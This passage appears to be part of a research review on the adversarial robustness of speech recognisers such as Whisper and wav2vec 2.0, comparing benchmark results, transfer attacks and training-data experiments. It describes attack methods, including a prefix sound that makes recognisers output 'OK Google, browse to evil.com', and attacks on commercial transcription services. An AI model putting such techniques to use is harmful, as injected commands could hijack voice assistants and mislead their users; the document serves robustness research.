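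Other experiments support the same conclusion. When Crawford and colleagues built the mislabelled training sets from perturbations designed not to affect the copies, the new classifiers got only 11.3% and 7.8% right, no better than guessing. Ilyas and colleagues had acknowledged that adversarial perturbations could have other causes. How much each cause contributes probably depends on the size of the perturbation, and nobody can translate these thresholds from pixels to audio.

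Researchers also disagree about what fragile features are. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), many of them may be small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose, rather than meaningless quirks of a dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are as useful as ordinary ones. If they were, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

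A rival explanation is that attacks exploit overlap between the features a network stores. A layer often represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so this interference stays small. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that attackers can activate combinations that never occur in natural data, making the interference add up. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports three experiments on toy models and an image classifier, suggesting that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial vulnerability. These experiments did not cover speech, though some overlap is unavoidable in Whisper's decoder because it scores more than 50,000 tokens from a much smaller vector.

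The evidence from speech is mostly about whether attacks transfer between models. If independently trained models learn the same fragile features, a perturbation made for one should often fool another. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, found that even targeted attacks transfer between self-supervised recognisers such as wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, and traced this mainly to self-supervised pretraining. Zhang and colleagues computed harmful directions for several speech encoders and extracted the direction they had most in common. On 30 clips, HuBERT's WER was 192% under the full attack, 155% under the shared direction alone, and 26% when the shared direction was removed from the attack. Because HuBERT was one of the models used to build the attack, this shows that the encoders share a weakness but is weaker evidence that the attack would work on other models.

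Whisper may not share all these weaknesses. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), attacks made without access to Whisper worked on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT but had almost no effect on Whisper small, even at an SNR of 20 dB. That result fits both accounts, since Whisper may rely on different fragile features, or the perturbations may have exploited blind spots that it doesn't have.

If fragile features are a large part of the problem, training on more web audio should have limited benefit. Varied recordings make a model less likely to rely on a pattern that works with just one microphone or accent, but not on a faint pattern that predicts the words in nearly every recording.

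### Movement and margin

Whatever makes a direction harmful, a perturbation changes the output only by moving the model's internal representation across a decision boundary. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, turned this into a precise condition for models that classify a whole clip, for example by speaker or spoken command. Let $z(x)$ be the representation passed to a linear classifier, which has weights $w_j$ and a constant $b_j$ for each class $j$. The distance from $z(x)$ to the boundary between the correct class $y$ and a rival $j$ is

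$$m_{yj}(x) = \frac{(w_y-w_j)\cdot z(x) + b_y - b_j}{\lVert w_y-w_j\rVert_2}$$

The margin $m(x)$ is the smallest of these distances. Moving the representation by some amount can reduce each distance by at most that amount, so the prediction is certain to survive if

$$\lVert z(x+\delta)-z(x)\rVert_2 < m(x)$$

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a representation can move far parallel to the boundary or away from it without changing the prediction. A model can become more robust if its representations move less or if its margin is larger. Mousavi and colleagues built a defence that uses both.

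Ordinary training doesn't directly control either quantity. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, falls as the gap between the scores for the right class and the others grows. As Mousavi and colleagues point out, a classifier can widen every gap by scaling up all its weights and constants by the same factor. This lowers the loss without moving the decision boundaries.

Whisper's decoder ends each step with a similar linear comparison between tokens, so the condition extends to transcripts if the decoder always picks the highest-scoring token. The transcript then can't change as long as the movement is smaller than the margin at every step, but one step with a small margin is enough to lose this guarantee. Olivier and Raj used beam search, which keeps several candidate transcripts and compares their total scores, so even small movements at every step might change which candidate scores highest.

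Measurements on speech models support the role of movement in the representation, with some exceptions. In models they had fine-tuned on Polish, Nafez and colleagues found that clips with more wrong characters under attack usually also had representations that moved further. Zhang and colleagues' perturbations for HuBERT grew as they passed through the network, and the cosine similarity between clean and attacked speech fell from 0.881 at the input layer to 0.079 at the last.

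Whisper's last-layer similarity of 0.854 under the same attack still corresponds to an angle of about 31 degrees. If the vectors keep their length, they move by about half that length. How harmful this is depends on the decoder's margins, which Zhang and colleagues did not measure.

### What the spectrogram and the decoder add

Whisper converts the waveform to a spectrogram before processing it, but PGD attacks still succeed, so attackers can find perturbations that survive the conversion. The spectrogram only halves the dimension, from 160,000 numbers to 80,000 for ten seconds of audio. In the linear formula, this narrows the gap between random and worst-case noise by just 3 dB.

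The logarithm in the spectrogram may even help attackers. It responds to relative changes, so a sound too faint to affect a loud part of the grid can greatly change a quiet one. This weakness is plausible, but the experiments on Whisper haven't isolated it. Some related evidence comes from smaller recognisers. In *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features* (2021), filtering out high frequencies in both training and use made targeted attacks succeed much less often, without raising errors on clean speech. Those recognisers had small vocabularies, and the attackers did not adapt their perturbations to the filter.

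*Hearing the Unspoken* suggests that attacks made for wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT fail on Whisper partly because Whisper uses a spectrogram, while those models process the waveform with learned filters. It also suggests that Whisper's decoder can use the surrounding words to repair a damaged passage. The perturbations covered only a three-second stretch, and the encoder could still use clean speech on both sides. These explanations are untested, and they concern perturbations computed for other models.

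If an attacker has Whisper's own weights, the decoder's knowledge of language may still correct a single misheard word, but once several words are wrong, it may lead the decoder to continue the wrong sentence fluently. Nafez and colleagues suggest that a recogniser has far more ways to go wrong than an ordinary classifier because it makes a long series of choices.

Olivier and Raj found that their usual targeted attack had trouble with Whisper, and that the first token was particularly hard to change to the one they wanted. They doubled its weight in the loss and used this version for all their targeted results. Token-by-token decoding would explain the difficulty, because the first token has no earlier words of the target sentence to support it, whereas each later token follows text that already makes it more likely. They did not test this explanation. An experimenter could separate the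 decoder's contribution by transcribing the same attacked audio twice, once normally and once with the correct earlier words supplied at every step. Any extra errors in the normal run would come from the decoder building on its own mistakes.

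## Training data, model size and architecture compared across recognisers

Whisper and the SpeechBrain transformer differ in training data, size and architecture, so comparing the two can't separate the effects of each. A test of many recognisers is more likely to separate them, because some models share an architecture but not their data, and others share their data but not their size. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 English recognisers on ordinary corruptions and attacked most of them. In its averages, the largest Whisper model withstands ordinary corruptions far better than wav2vec 2.0 but does worse when an attacker fits a perturbation to each clip. That reversal comes almost entirely from one of the benchmark's two English datasets.

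### What the benchmark tests

Speech Robust Bench has 114 test scenarios. A few use real recordings of meetings, dinner parties and accented speech. For most of the others, Shah and colleagues altered clean recordings from LibriSpeech audiobooks, TED talks in the TEDLIUM dataset, and Spanish audiobooks. To simulate background noise, they mixed each clip with a random recording from a noise collection, trimmed or repeated to match the clip's length and scaled to a chosen SNR. To simulate a room, they convolved the speech with the room's impulse response, which adds a delayed, fainter copy for every echo. Other scenarios change the speed or pitch, remove high or low frequencies, or add effects such as chorus and tremolo. Most come in four severities. For background noise, the appendix lists SNRs of 30, 20, 10 and 0 dB, but the main text gives a range of 40 to 10 dB.

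The benchmark also includes two attacks. One is untargeted PGD, which computes a separate perturbation for each clip. The other uses a universal perturbation for all clips. Shah and colleagues adjusted this perturbation on a set of held-out clips (500 for LibriSpeech) until enough of the transcripts had a high character error rate, then added it to test clips they had not used in the search. They ran both attacks at 40, 30, 20 and 10 dB. The appendix doesn't give the number of PGD steps, so it is unclear how thorough the PGD search was.

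The basic measure is added WER, the error rate in a scenario minus the error rate on clean speech, in percentage points. For ordinary corruptions, Shah and colleagues divide this by a difficulty score $q$. Their published figures match

$$\text{normalised added WER} = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{WER}_{\text{corrupted}} - \mathrm{WER}_{\text{clean}}}{q}$$

The score $q$ rises as the corruption lowers audio quality. It is based on quality estimates from PESQ and from DNSMOS, a neural network that predicts listeners' ratings, scaled to average 50. Added errors count for more on audio that should be easy. Accented English has a $q$ of 33, so one added percentage point of error counts as about three. A dinner party recorded from across the room has a $q$ of 102, so one added point counts as about one.

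The attack results are in plain percentage points rather than normalised, because PGD computes a different perturbation for each model. Normalising them would give each model its own difficulty scores, and a model could then look more robust just because the perturbation computed against it lowered the estimated audio quality more. The attack results therefore aren't directly comparable with the normalised ones.

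### Where Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 change places

On ordinary corruptions, Whisper large-v2 averages 13.0 on the normalised scale, where lower is better, and a large wav2vec 2.0 model trained only on LibriSpeech averages 42.4. Whisper does better in every category, from accents to room echo. Whisper loses more than wav2vec 2.0 under the clip-specific attack (53.6 points against 31.1), but less under a perturbation shared across clips (6.2 points against 16.6).

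These averages combine two datasets with very different results. Shah and colleagues label their separate scores for ordinary corruptions as normalised, but the scores appear to be plain percentage points, because dividing the accent and meeting scores by $q$ gives the published averages.

| Test | Whisper large-v2, LibriSpeech | wav2vec 2.0 large, LibriSpeech | Whisper large-v2, TED talks | wav2vec 2.0 large, TED talks |
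|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech: WER (%) | 3.9 | 3.0 | 12.1 | 16.5 |
| Ordinary corruptions: added WER (points) | 3.5 | 18.9 | 4.0 | 20.4 |
| Shared perturbation: added WER (points) | 3.4 | 29.0 | 9.0 | 4.2 |
| Clip-specific attack: added WER (points) | 43.6 | 44.3 | 63.6 | 17.9 |

The clip-specific attack does the same damage to Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 on LibriSpeech, and wav2vec 2.0 does better only on TED talks. Under the shared perturbation, Whisper does better only on LibriSpeech. On Spanish audiobooks, Whisper large-v2 loses 65.0 points to the clip-specific attack and a large Spanish wav2vec 2.0 model loses 71.0, so wav2vec 2.0 has no advantage there either.

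The evidence that Whisper is worse under attack is therefore weak. The evidence that its advantage on ordinary corruptions doesn't carry over to attacks is much clearer. On LibriSpeech, ordinary corruptions add more than five times as many errors to wav2vec 2.0 as to Whisper, while the clip-specific attack adds about the same number to both. Olivier and Raj found a similar near tie between Whisper small and the SpeechBrain model.

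All six of the wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models that Shah and colleagues attacked lost between 26 and 43 fewer points on TED talks than on LibriSpeech. Shah and colleagues noticed this difference but didn't explain it. CTC can't fully explain it, because MMS, a multilingual CTC model from Meta, lost more on TED talks (53.1 points) than on LibriSpeech (44.6). The six models may be harder to fool on TED talks, or the search may have worked badly there, and the published scores would look the same either way.

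### Size and hours of training data

Shah and colleagues fitted separate straight lines relating the models' added WER to the number of parameters and to the hours of training data. Larger models tended to be more robust to both corruptions and attacks, while more training data made little difference. Models with fewer errors on clean speech also tended to be more robust, but this relationship was much weaker for attacks.

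Comparing models within a family removes some of the other differences. The last three columns show added WER in percentage points.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Hours of training audio | Ordinary corruptions, LibriSpeech | Clip-specific attack, LibriSpeech | Clip-specific attack, TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper base | 74 | 680,000 | 19.8 | 96.7 | 80.3 |
| Whisper small | 244 | 680,000 | 9.2 | 71.1 | 69.8 |
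| Whisper medium | 769 | 680,000 | 6.0 | 51.9 | 61.3 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 1,550 | 680,000 | 3.5 | 43.6 | 63.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 95 | 960 | 23.8 | 53.6 | 19.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 317 | 960 | 18.9 | 44.3 | 17.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 317 | 60,000 | 12.6 | 58.0 | 24.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, varied pretraining | 317 | 63,000 | 13.6 | 61.0 | 17.9 |
| HuBERT large | 317 | 60,000 | 10.6 | 50.0 | 13.9 |
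| HuBERT extra large | 964 | 60,000 | 13.2 | 54.4 | 19.1 |

Larger Whisper models are clearly more robust, as they were in the first attack study on Whisper, although medium does slightly better than large-v2 on TED talks. The larger wav2vec 2.0 model also does better than the smaller one, but the larger HuBERT model does worse than the smaller one in all three columns.

At similar sizes, wav2vec 2.0 is much more robust to attack than Whisper. On LibriSpeech, Whisper small loses 71.1 points under attack, while the slightly bigger wav2vec 2.0 large loses 44.3. Whisper matches wav2vec 2.0 large only with about five times as many parameters. Whisper base and wav2vec 2.0 large degrade about equally under ordinary corruptions of LibriSpeech, but Whisper base loses more than twice as many points under attack. Some of this gap may come from the long stretches of invented text that Whisper can produce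 under attack, which Prescott and colleagues' results also suggested.

The finding about hours of data is harder to interpret, because a line fitted to hours alone doesn't hold model size constant. The Whisper models have by far the most training data, but they include some of the smallest models in the benchmark, and these do badly under attack, because of their size or for some other reason, which could hide a real benefit of data. The hours also differ in kind, since all of Whisper's audio came with transcripts, while most of the 60,000 hours behind HuBERT and the later wav2vec 2.0 models had none.

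The three large wav2vec 2.0 models give a better comparison, since they have the same architecture and number of parameters. Two of them were trained on more than 60 times as much audio as the third, which was trained only on LibriSpeech. When tested on LibriSpeech, these two are harmed about a third less by ordinary corruptions than the LibriSpeech-only model, but about a third more by the attack. On TED talks, one of the two does worse than the LibriSpeech-only model under attack and the other does equally well. More audio evidently helped with natural noise but gave no protection against the attack. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because one of the models also used self-training, which means it trained on transcripts it had generated itself.

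Accuracy on clean speech is a poor guide to accuracy under attack. A 1.1-billion-parameter CTC model from NVIDIA's Parakeet family has a WER of only 6.0% on clean speech, but the clip-specific attack raises it by 71.2 points. The same attack adds 31.1 points to the WER of wav2vec 2.0 large, trained on LibriSpeech, which is 9.7% on clean speech.

All these trends rest on few independent cases. Only 15 English models have a score for the clip-specific attack on LibriSpeech, and 11 of them are versions of Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT. Versions of one model share most of their design and often their data, so the benchmark effectively compares about seven families. Some averages are also incomplete. Canary, another NVIDIA model, loses 61.7 points on average, but that average covers only LibriSpeech, while wav2vec 2.0's much lower average includes the TED talks, on which it does well.

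### Do CTC models resist attacks better?

Shah and colleagues conclude that CTC models are the most robust to attacks, although they do worse than other architectures on ordinary corruptions. But most of their CTC models are also self-supervised models fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, and their encoder-decoder group includes the smallest Whisper models, so the difference could come from pretraining or model size instead of CTC.

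Two Parakeet models allow a closer comparison because each has 1.1 billion parameters and 64,000 hours of training data. One uses CTC, and the other is a transducer, which takes into account the text it has already written as it moves through the audio. The CTC model loses 71.2 points to the clip-specific attack and the transducer loses 69.1, so CTC brings no advantage here. Whisper large-v2, an encoder-decoder, has the smallest loss of all 15 models on LibriSpeech, though by less than a point.

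An earlier experiment by Olivier and Raj, whose attack software the benchmark uses, had the opposite result. They tested two encoder-decoder recognisers trained on LibriSpeech, and also tested each encoder alone with CTC decoding, so the training data and encoder stayed the same. Under PGD, the complete encoder-decoders made fewer errors than the CTC versions, though gradient obfuscation may explain the difference.

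The loss function is another confounder. PGD attacks a model by raising its training loss. For a CTC model, that loss depends on the total probability of all the frame-label sequences that reduce to the correct transcript, whereas Whisper's loss is a sum over tokens. Raising one of these losses may cause more word errors than raising the other. If so, a model can score well because raising its loss is a less effective way to cause errors, even if the model is no more robust.

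PGD seems to underestimate the vulnerability of wav2vec 2.0. *Hearing the Unspoken* describes an attack on a three-second stretch of speech at an SNR of 20 dB. PGD, given 40 steps, the whole recording and the correct transcript, raised the WER of a large wav2vec 2.0 model from 2.1% to 17.0%. A trained neural network raised it to 35.6%, although it received only the one second of speech before the stretch and a language model's guess at the coming words. The network beat PGD in 11 of the 12 timings tested. PGD could have produced any of the network's perturbations, so it missed some that were much more harmful than those it found.

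### How much the choice of attack matters

Whisper's score also depends on the attack. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, ran several attacks on Whisper small, which had a WER of 4.8% on their clean LibriSpeech clips. PGD raised it to 61.1%, and two related methods that add momentum to the steps raised it to 77.7% and 78.8%. An attack called SlothSpeech raised it to 39.5%, while a sound designed to make Whisper write nothing raised it to 99.5%. The attacks have different aims, so these figures don't simply rank them by strength. But the 60-point range for this one model is larger than most differences between models in Speech Robust Bench.

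Averaging over attack strengths also hides differences between models. The benchmark's clip-specific score is a mean over 40, 30, 20 and 10 dB, and the perturbation at 10 dB has about 32 times the amplitude of the one at 40 dB. Suppose one model loses 5, 20, 60 and 95 points at these four levels and another loses 35, 43, 49 and 53. Both average 45, but the first would be the better choice against inaudible perturbations and the second against loud ones.

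A few very long wrong transcripts can also dominate the average. Under the clip-specific attack on Spanish audiobooks, Whisper tiny gains 269.9 points, which is only possible if it outputs a lot of extra text. Scores at each SNR, with insertions counted separately, would show whether Whisper loses more of the original words than wav2vec 2.0 or just adds more new ones.

The results for shared perturbations are particularly erratic. On TED talks, the English-only version of Whisper tiny loses 51.7 points and the multilingual version loses 1.3. On LibriSpeech, they lose 9.4 and 22.5 points respectively. This is hard to explain by any property of the two models. More likely, the search failed to find an effective sound in some cases.

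### Newer recognisers attacked directly

A shared sound can be very effective against Whisper if it comes before the speech rather than over it. *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) used the weights of 13 recognisers to compute sounds of about one second, one for each model and aim. It learned each sound on one set of LibriSpeech clips and tested it on another. Since the sound doesn't overlap with the speech, it isn't a faint perturbation in the usual sense, and its effect can't be compared with a score at a given SNR.

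Liu and colleagues tried to make models including Whisper large-v3, its turbo version and Meta's Omnilingual ASR begin each transcript with "Give me a wrong answer" and then transcribe the speech as usual. Omnilingual ASR is a good test of architecture because it comes with either a CTC output or a decoder that writes token by token, on top of the same speech encoder. The choice of output made practically no difference. The attack succeeded on 99.8% of clips for the smaller CTC version and 99.6% for the larger one, compared with 100% and 99.9% for the versions with a decoder.

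Liu and colleagues also tried to replace the whole transcript with "OK Google, browse to evil.com", but only for models with a decoder, because the attack relies on making the decoder end the transcript before it gets to the real speech.

| Model | Clips with exactly the chosen transcript (%) |
|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 95.3 |
| Whisper base | 98.7 |
| Whisper small | 99.6 |
| Whisper medium | 98.8 |
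| Whisper large-v3 | 83.9 |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 96.0 |
| Omnilingual ASR, 300 million parameters | 91.5 |
| Omnilingual ASR, 1 billion parameters | 91.8 |

Large-v3 is the hardest to control, but attack success doesn't fall steadily with size, since tiny is harder to control than small. Liu and colleagues chose the length and volume limit of the sound separately for each model, so small differences in the table mean little. Even large-v3 output the attacker's sentence for five clips in six. Whisper large-v2's loss of only 6.2 points to the benchmark's shared perturbation is therefore not evidence that Whisper resists shared sounds in general.

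### Attacks carried over from another model

Commercial services don't publish their weights, so an outsider has to compute the perturbation on other models, called surrogates, and hope that it also works on the service. A low error rate under such an attack can mean that the tested model is robust, or just that it differs from the surrogates, so these scores don't belong in the same ranking as scores from attacks on a model's own weights.

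Adversarial perturbations can transfer easily to self-supervised models. Olivier and Raj computed perturbations on the public wav2vec 2.0 base encoder, without using any transcripts. At 30 dB, these raised WER from 3.5% to 48.8% for a recogniser fine-tuned from that encoder, while the WER of a transformer trained only on transcribed speech stayed at 4.1%. A wav2vec 2.0 recogniser may therefore do fairly well under PGD but still be easy to attack without access to its final weights.

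How well an attack transfers between two models also depends on which one it was computed on. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, perturbations computed on wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's WER to as much as 19%, while those computed on HuBERT raised wav2vec 2.0's to 12% at most. Liao and colleagues found that most attacks computed on Whisper small had little effect on CTC models. They did better by altering the speech as represented inside WavLM, a self-supervised model, and turning the result back into sound. With Whisper small as the surrogate, this method gave WERs of 42.1% for wav2vec 2.0 and 39.8% for HuBERT. The weak transfer between Whisper and CTC models therefore depends partly on the attack method.

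Zhang and colleagues attacked four open recognisers and three commercial services without using any of their weights. They computed each perturbation to change the internal representations of HuBERT, Whisper's encoder and a speech tokenizer, along with a simple set of spectral features. As a control, they added random noise to the same clips. The table shows their results for 200 English clips from many speakers. The random noise had an average SNR of 15.2 dB and the perturbations 17.6 dB, so the random noise was slightly louder.

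| Recogniser | Clean: WER (%) | Random noise: WER (%) | Carried-over attack: WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR | 1.0 | 1.7 | 37.4 |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 1.4 | 3.9 | 103.9 |
| FireRedASR | 5.9 | 11.0 | 65.4 |
| Fun-ASR | 1.0 | 2.1 | 63.8 |
| iFlytek (commercial) | 1.9 | 3.5 | 71.7 |
| Doubao (commercial) | 3.0 | 2.7 | 29.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini-transcribe (commercial) | 1.9 | 9.8 | 49.5 |

Random noise raises the WER by at most eight points, while the attack raises it by more than 26 in every case. This is good evidence that the gap between natural-noise and adversarial robustness persists in recent recognisers, including commercial ones. However, the perturbations were easy to hear. Twenty listeners rated the attacked audio 3.0 out of 5 for quality, and Zhang and colleagues compare the noise to that of a café or street. The test therefore doesn't show how these systems would cope with quieter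 perturbations, at 35 or 40 dB.

The ranking isn't a reliable guide to which recogniser is the most robust. The Qwen3-ASR version in the table has only 0.6 billion parameters, yet its WER under attack is the lowest of the four open models. It may be more robust, or the surrogates may be a poor match for it. The order also changes with the language. On Chinese clips, iFlytek's WER under attack is 19.2%, far below its 71.7% in English, while GPT-4o-mini-transcribe's is 60.1%, higher than in English.

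Other attacks on commercial services have altered the sound much more. The method in *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) fooled all four services it was tried on. When Zhang and colleagues ran it on their own clips, the average SNR was −2.4 dB, so the change to the waveform was larger than the speech. This figure probably overstates how much noise a listener would hear, because the method regenerates the audio from an altered internal representation. But listeners also rated the audio only 1.7 out of 5 for how much the speaker still sounded like the original. The method's success shows that a service can fail on heavily altered speech, which is a much weaker finding than failure under a faint perturbation.

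## Experiments that add noise or hours to the training data

Released recognisers differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to isolate the effect of training data. Even the three large wav2vec 2.0 models in Speech Robust Bench, which share an architecture, differ in both training method and data.

Separating out the effect of data requires training the same model twice. Ngo and colleagues use the term relative robustness for the difference in performance between a model with some robustness intervention, such as extra training data, and a model without it. Applied to attacks, this becomes

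$$\tau = \mathrm{WER}_{\text{attack}}(f) - \mathrm{WER}_{\text{attack}}(f')$$

where $f$ is the original model, $f'$ is the model trained with the intervention, and the attacker computes new perturbations for each. A positive $\tau$ means that the intervention helped. Two experiments on speech recognisers come close to measuring this, one by adding noise to the training audio and the other by adding hours.

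### Adding noise to 100 hours of audiobooks

In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) trained four kinds of recogniser on the same 100 hours of clean LibriSpeech. Two are encoder-decoders with recurrent layers, which process audio one step at a time, and they use vocabularies of 5,000 and 1,000 word pieces. The third is a transformer, and the fourth is a CTC model built on a public wav2vec 2.0 model already trained to transcribe LibriSpeech.

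Pizzi and colleagues trained each recogniser in three ways. The baseline version used only the original recordings. The second version added copies played 5% faster and 5% slower. The fully augmented version had the speed changes, background noise drawn from 843 recordings and mixed in at random signal-to-noise ratios, and echo on 10% of the files. The team then ran Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack on all 12 models, with 300 clips per model and up to 3,000 steps per clip.

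| Recogniser | Added in training | WER on noisy clips (%) | Attack success (%) | Perturbation relative to speech (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, 5,000 word pieces | Nothing | 19.5 | 88.3 | −27.2 |
| | Speed changes | 20.0 | 86.0 | −27.5 |
| | Speed changes, noise, echo | 11.5 | 74.0 | −23.9 |
| Recurrent, 1,000 word pieces | Nothing | 21.1 | 98.3 | −42.0 |
| | Speed changes | 20.0 | 99.6 | −41.1 |
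| | Speed changes, noise, echo | 14.4 | 96.0 | −37.7 |
| Transformer | Nothing | 19.9 | 100.0 | −56.3 |
| | Speed changes | 19.5 | 100.0 | −54.5 |
| | Speed changes, noise, echo | 18.9 | 100.0 | −54.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Nothing | 5.4 | 100.0 | −35.4 |
| | Speed changes | 5.1 | 99.6 | −29.6 |
| | Speed changes, noise, echo | 5.1 | 100.0 | −35.4 |

The last column uses Carlini and Wagner's scale, so a number closer to zero means that the attacker needed a louder sound.

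Full augmentation helped the recurrent model with 5,000 word pieces most clearly. It made 41% fewer errors on noisy clips, and the attack succeeded on 222 clips instead of 265, a drop too large to be explained by the choice of clips. The perturbations were also 3.3 dB louder, but some of that increase may reflect the extra failures, because the averages seem to include failed attacks and Carlini and Wagner's method lowers its volume limit only after it succeeds. The recurrent model with 1,000 word pieces gives cleaner evidence on loudness, because the attack nearly always succeeded on it with or without augmentation. After full augmentation, the attack needed perturbations 4.3 dB louder, or about 1.6 times the amplitude.

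With full augmentation, the attack still succeeded on every clip for the other two recognisers, using perturbations 1.4 dB louder for the transformer and no louder for wav2vec 2.0. They also gained little robustness to natural noise, making only about 5% fewer errors on noisy clips. Pizzi and colleagues suggest that this is because these recognisers rely more on pretrained components. If so, adding noise to the last 100 hours of training may have changed the models too little to test whether one kind of robustness leads to the other.

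The recognisers that improved under natural noise were also the ones that improved under attack, as Ford and colleagues' argument for a link between the two predicts. The gains are small, which is consistent with their half-space model. In that model, even a hundredfold cut in noise errors forces an attacker to make the perturbation only about 4 dB louder.

In Pizzi and colleagues' experiments, noise augmentation modestly improved the adversarial robustness of two recurrent models and did not seriously harm the others. These results don't support their broader conclusion that it helps "across the board", on which they recommend it as a standard part of training. The choice of architecture made a much bigger difference. Without augmentation, the attack succeeded against the transformer with a perturbation 29 dB fainter than it needed against the recurrent model with 5,000 word pieces. Part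 of that gap may come from the attack rather than the models, since Olivier and Raj also found that Carlini and Wagner's method worked poorly against recurrent networks.

When wav2vec 2.0 was trained with speed changes alone, the attacker needed a sound 5.8 dB louder, the largest gain in the experiment, and the average number of steps before the first success rose from 155 to 343. Oddly, the fully augmented version, which also included speed changes, had almost the same results as the baseline. If the speed changes really made wav2vec 2.0 more robust, adding noise and echo must have cancelled the benefit almost exactly.

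A more likely explanation is that two training runs of the same model can differ by several decibels by chance. Pizzi and colleagues trained one model for each combination, so they couldn't measure this variation. Their significance test compares the perturbations made for two particular models, so the result might not hold if those models were retrained. If chance can produce a gain of 5.8 dB, it could also produce gains of 3 or 4 dB. The recurrent results are more convincing than the wav2vec 2.0 result because two recurrent models changed in the same direction and both became much better in noise.

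A failed targeted attack can also ruin a transcript. The study's demonstration page, *Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, has a clip of someone saying "they of course must all be altered", which the attacker tried to turn into "look at that he held out his hand". The fully augmented model transcribed it as "look at that he'll be out of it". This counts as a failed attack, although none of the original meaning survived. Across all 300 clips, the fully augmented recurrent model with 5,000 word pieces had a WER of 14.9% against the attacker's sentences. Since successful attacks contribute no errors to that figure, the failed ones must have averaged about 57%, so many of them probably contained a good part of the target.

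Untargeted attacks would measure this kind of damage better. The demonstration page has four examples made with two attacks that don't use gradients. The fully augmented model made fewer errors than the baseline on all four, but four selected examples are too few to tell how large the benefit is.

### Adding hours of parliamentary speech

Pizzi and colleagues suspected that augmentation helped partly by giving the models more audio and greater variety. Nafez and colleagues tested whether quantity mattered by fine-tuning Whisper medium and a large multilingual wav2vec 2.0 model on 1,000 hours of recordings from the Polish parliament, in one pass. They saved a copy of each model after 30 hours and then at 100-hour intervals, and tested the copies on another 10 hours from the same collection. As in their main experiment, they computed the perturbations on the original public models.

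The WER on clean speech fell steadily as the training hours increased. The WER under attack fell by only 4 to 5 percentage points between 30 and 1,000 hours, an average of less than one point per doubling, and was still about 82% at 1,000 hours.

Even this small improvement may not be a gain in robustness. Fine-tuning moves a model away from the public version, so perturbations computed on the public version should gradually become less effective against it. An attacker with the fine-tuned weights could reuse the same perturbations or find more damaging ones, so the worst-case WER after fine-tuning on 1,000 hours is at least about 82%. The experiment can't show how much higher it is, or whether it fell as the hours increased.

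Nafez and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability is fundamental and doesn't come from too little fine-tuning data. For attacks carried over from a public model, their results are good evidence that adding ordinary recordings of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. They are weaker evidence about web-scale training. Recordings from one parliament add many hours but little variety in rooms, microphones or ways of speaking, and Whisper's natural robustness seems to come from that variety. Whisper medium had also been trained on 680,000 hours of audio before the experiment. And the copies all came from a single training run, so the later ones had more training steps as well as more data.

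### Whisper medium and large-v3-turbo

The same paper also includes direct attacks on two unmodified Whisper models that are similar in size but differ greatly in training data. According to OpenAI's model card, medium has 769 million parameters and large-v3-turbo has 809 million. Turbo was trained on about seven times as much audio, though most of that audio had machine-made transcripts.

Turbo is better than medium on ordinary speech. *Model Card for Lite-Whisper large-v3-turbo*, which describes compressed versions of Whisper, lists average WERs of 14.8% for medium and 10.1% for turbo on ESB, a group of benchmark datasets. Turbo also makes fewer errors on clean speech in all three languages Nafez and colleagues tested. Under attack at an SNR of at least 27 dB, it has no consistent advantage.

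| Language | Medium, attacked: WER (%) | Turbo, attacked: WER (%) | Medium, attacked: character error rate (%) | Turbo, attacked: character error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 118.1 | 128.0 | 83.2 | 78.8 |
| Portuguese | 147.9 | 158.6 | 86.7 | 89.1 |
| Arabic | 164.2 | 158.4 | 85.2 | 79.7 |

In Polish, turbo has a higher word error rate (WER) than medium but a lower character error rate. Averaged over the three languages, turbo's WER is 5 points higher than medium's and its character error rate is 2.5 points lower. Nafez and colleagues tested about four hours of speech per language and give no error bars, because repeating the experiments would have taken too many resources. The differences are too small and inconsistent to establish that either model is more robust.

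Nafez and colleagues also found that the extra text behind these high word error rates was either repetition or fluent text unrelated to the audio. In one example, Whisper under attack transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late as a credit to the volunteers who subtitle videos on Amara, followed by thanks for watching. Whisper probably learned such phrases from web captions. Its training data may therefore influence what it writes when an attack succeeds, even if more data doesn't make attacks less likely to succeed.

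Medium and turbo have similar parameter counts but very different designs. Medium has 306 million parameters in its encoder and 457 million in its decoder, while turbo has 635 million and 172 million. Turbo also uses a finer spectrogram. Its larger encoder might make it more robust and its shallow decoder less so, or the reverse. Either difference could make an effect of the extra data hard to detect.

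The attack was too strong to distinguish the two models well, but the comparison still makes it implausible that this much extra audio brought substantial adversarial robustness. If it had, turbo should have kept many more of the words than medium did.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to train otherwise identical recognisers on growing shares of the same web audio and then attack each one using its own weights. Radford and colleagues trained such a series to test the effect of dataset size but measured only ordinary errors. OpenAI's list of public Whisper models doesn't include the ones trained on smaller shares, so outsiders can't attack them. A search of research papers from 2025 onwards didn't find this experiment, though it may exist under a different description.

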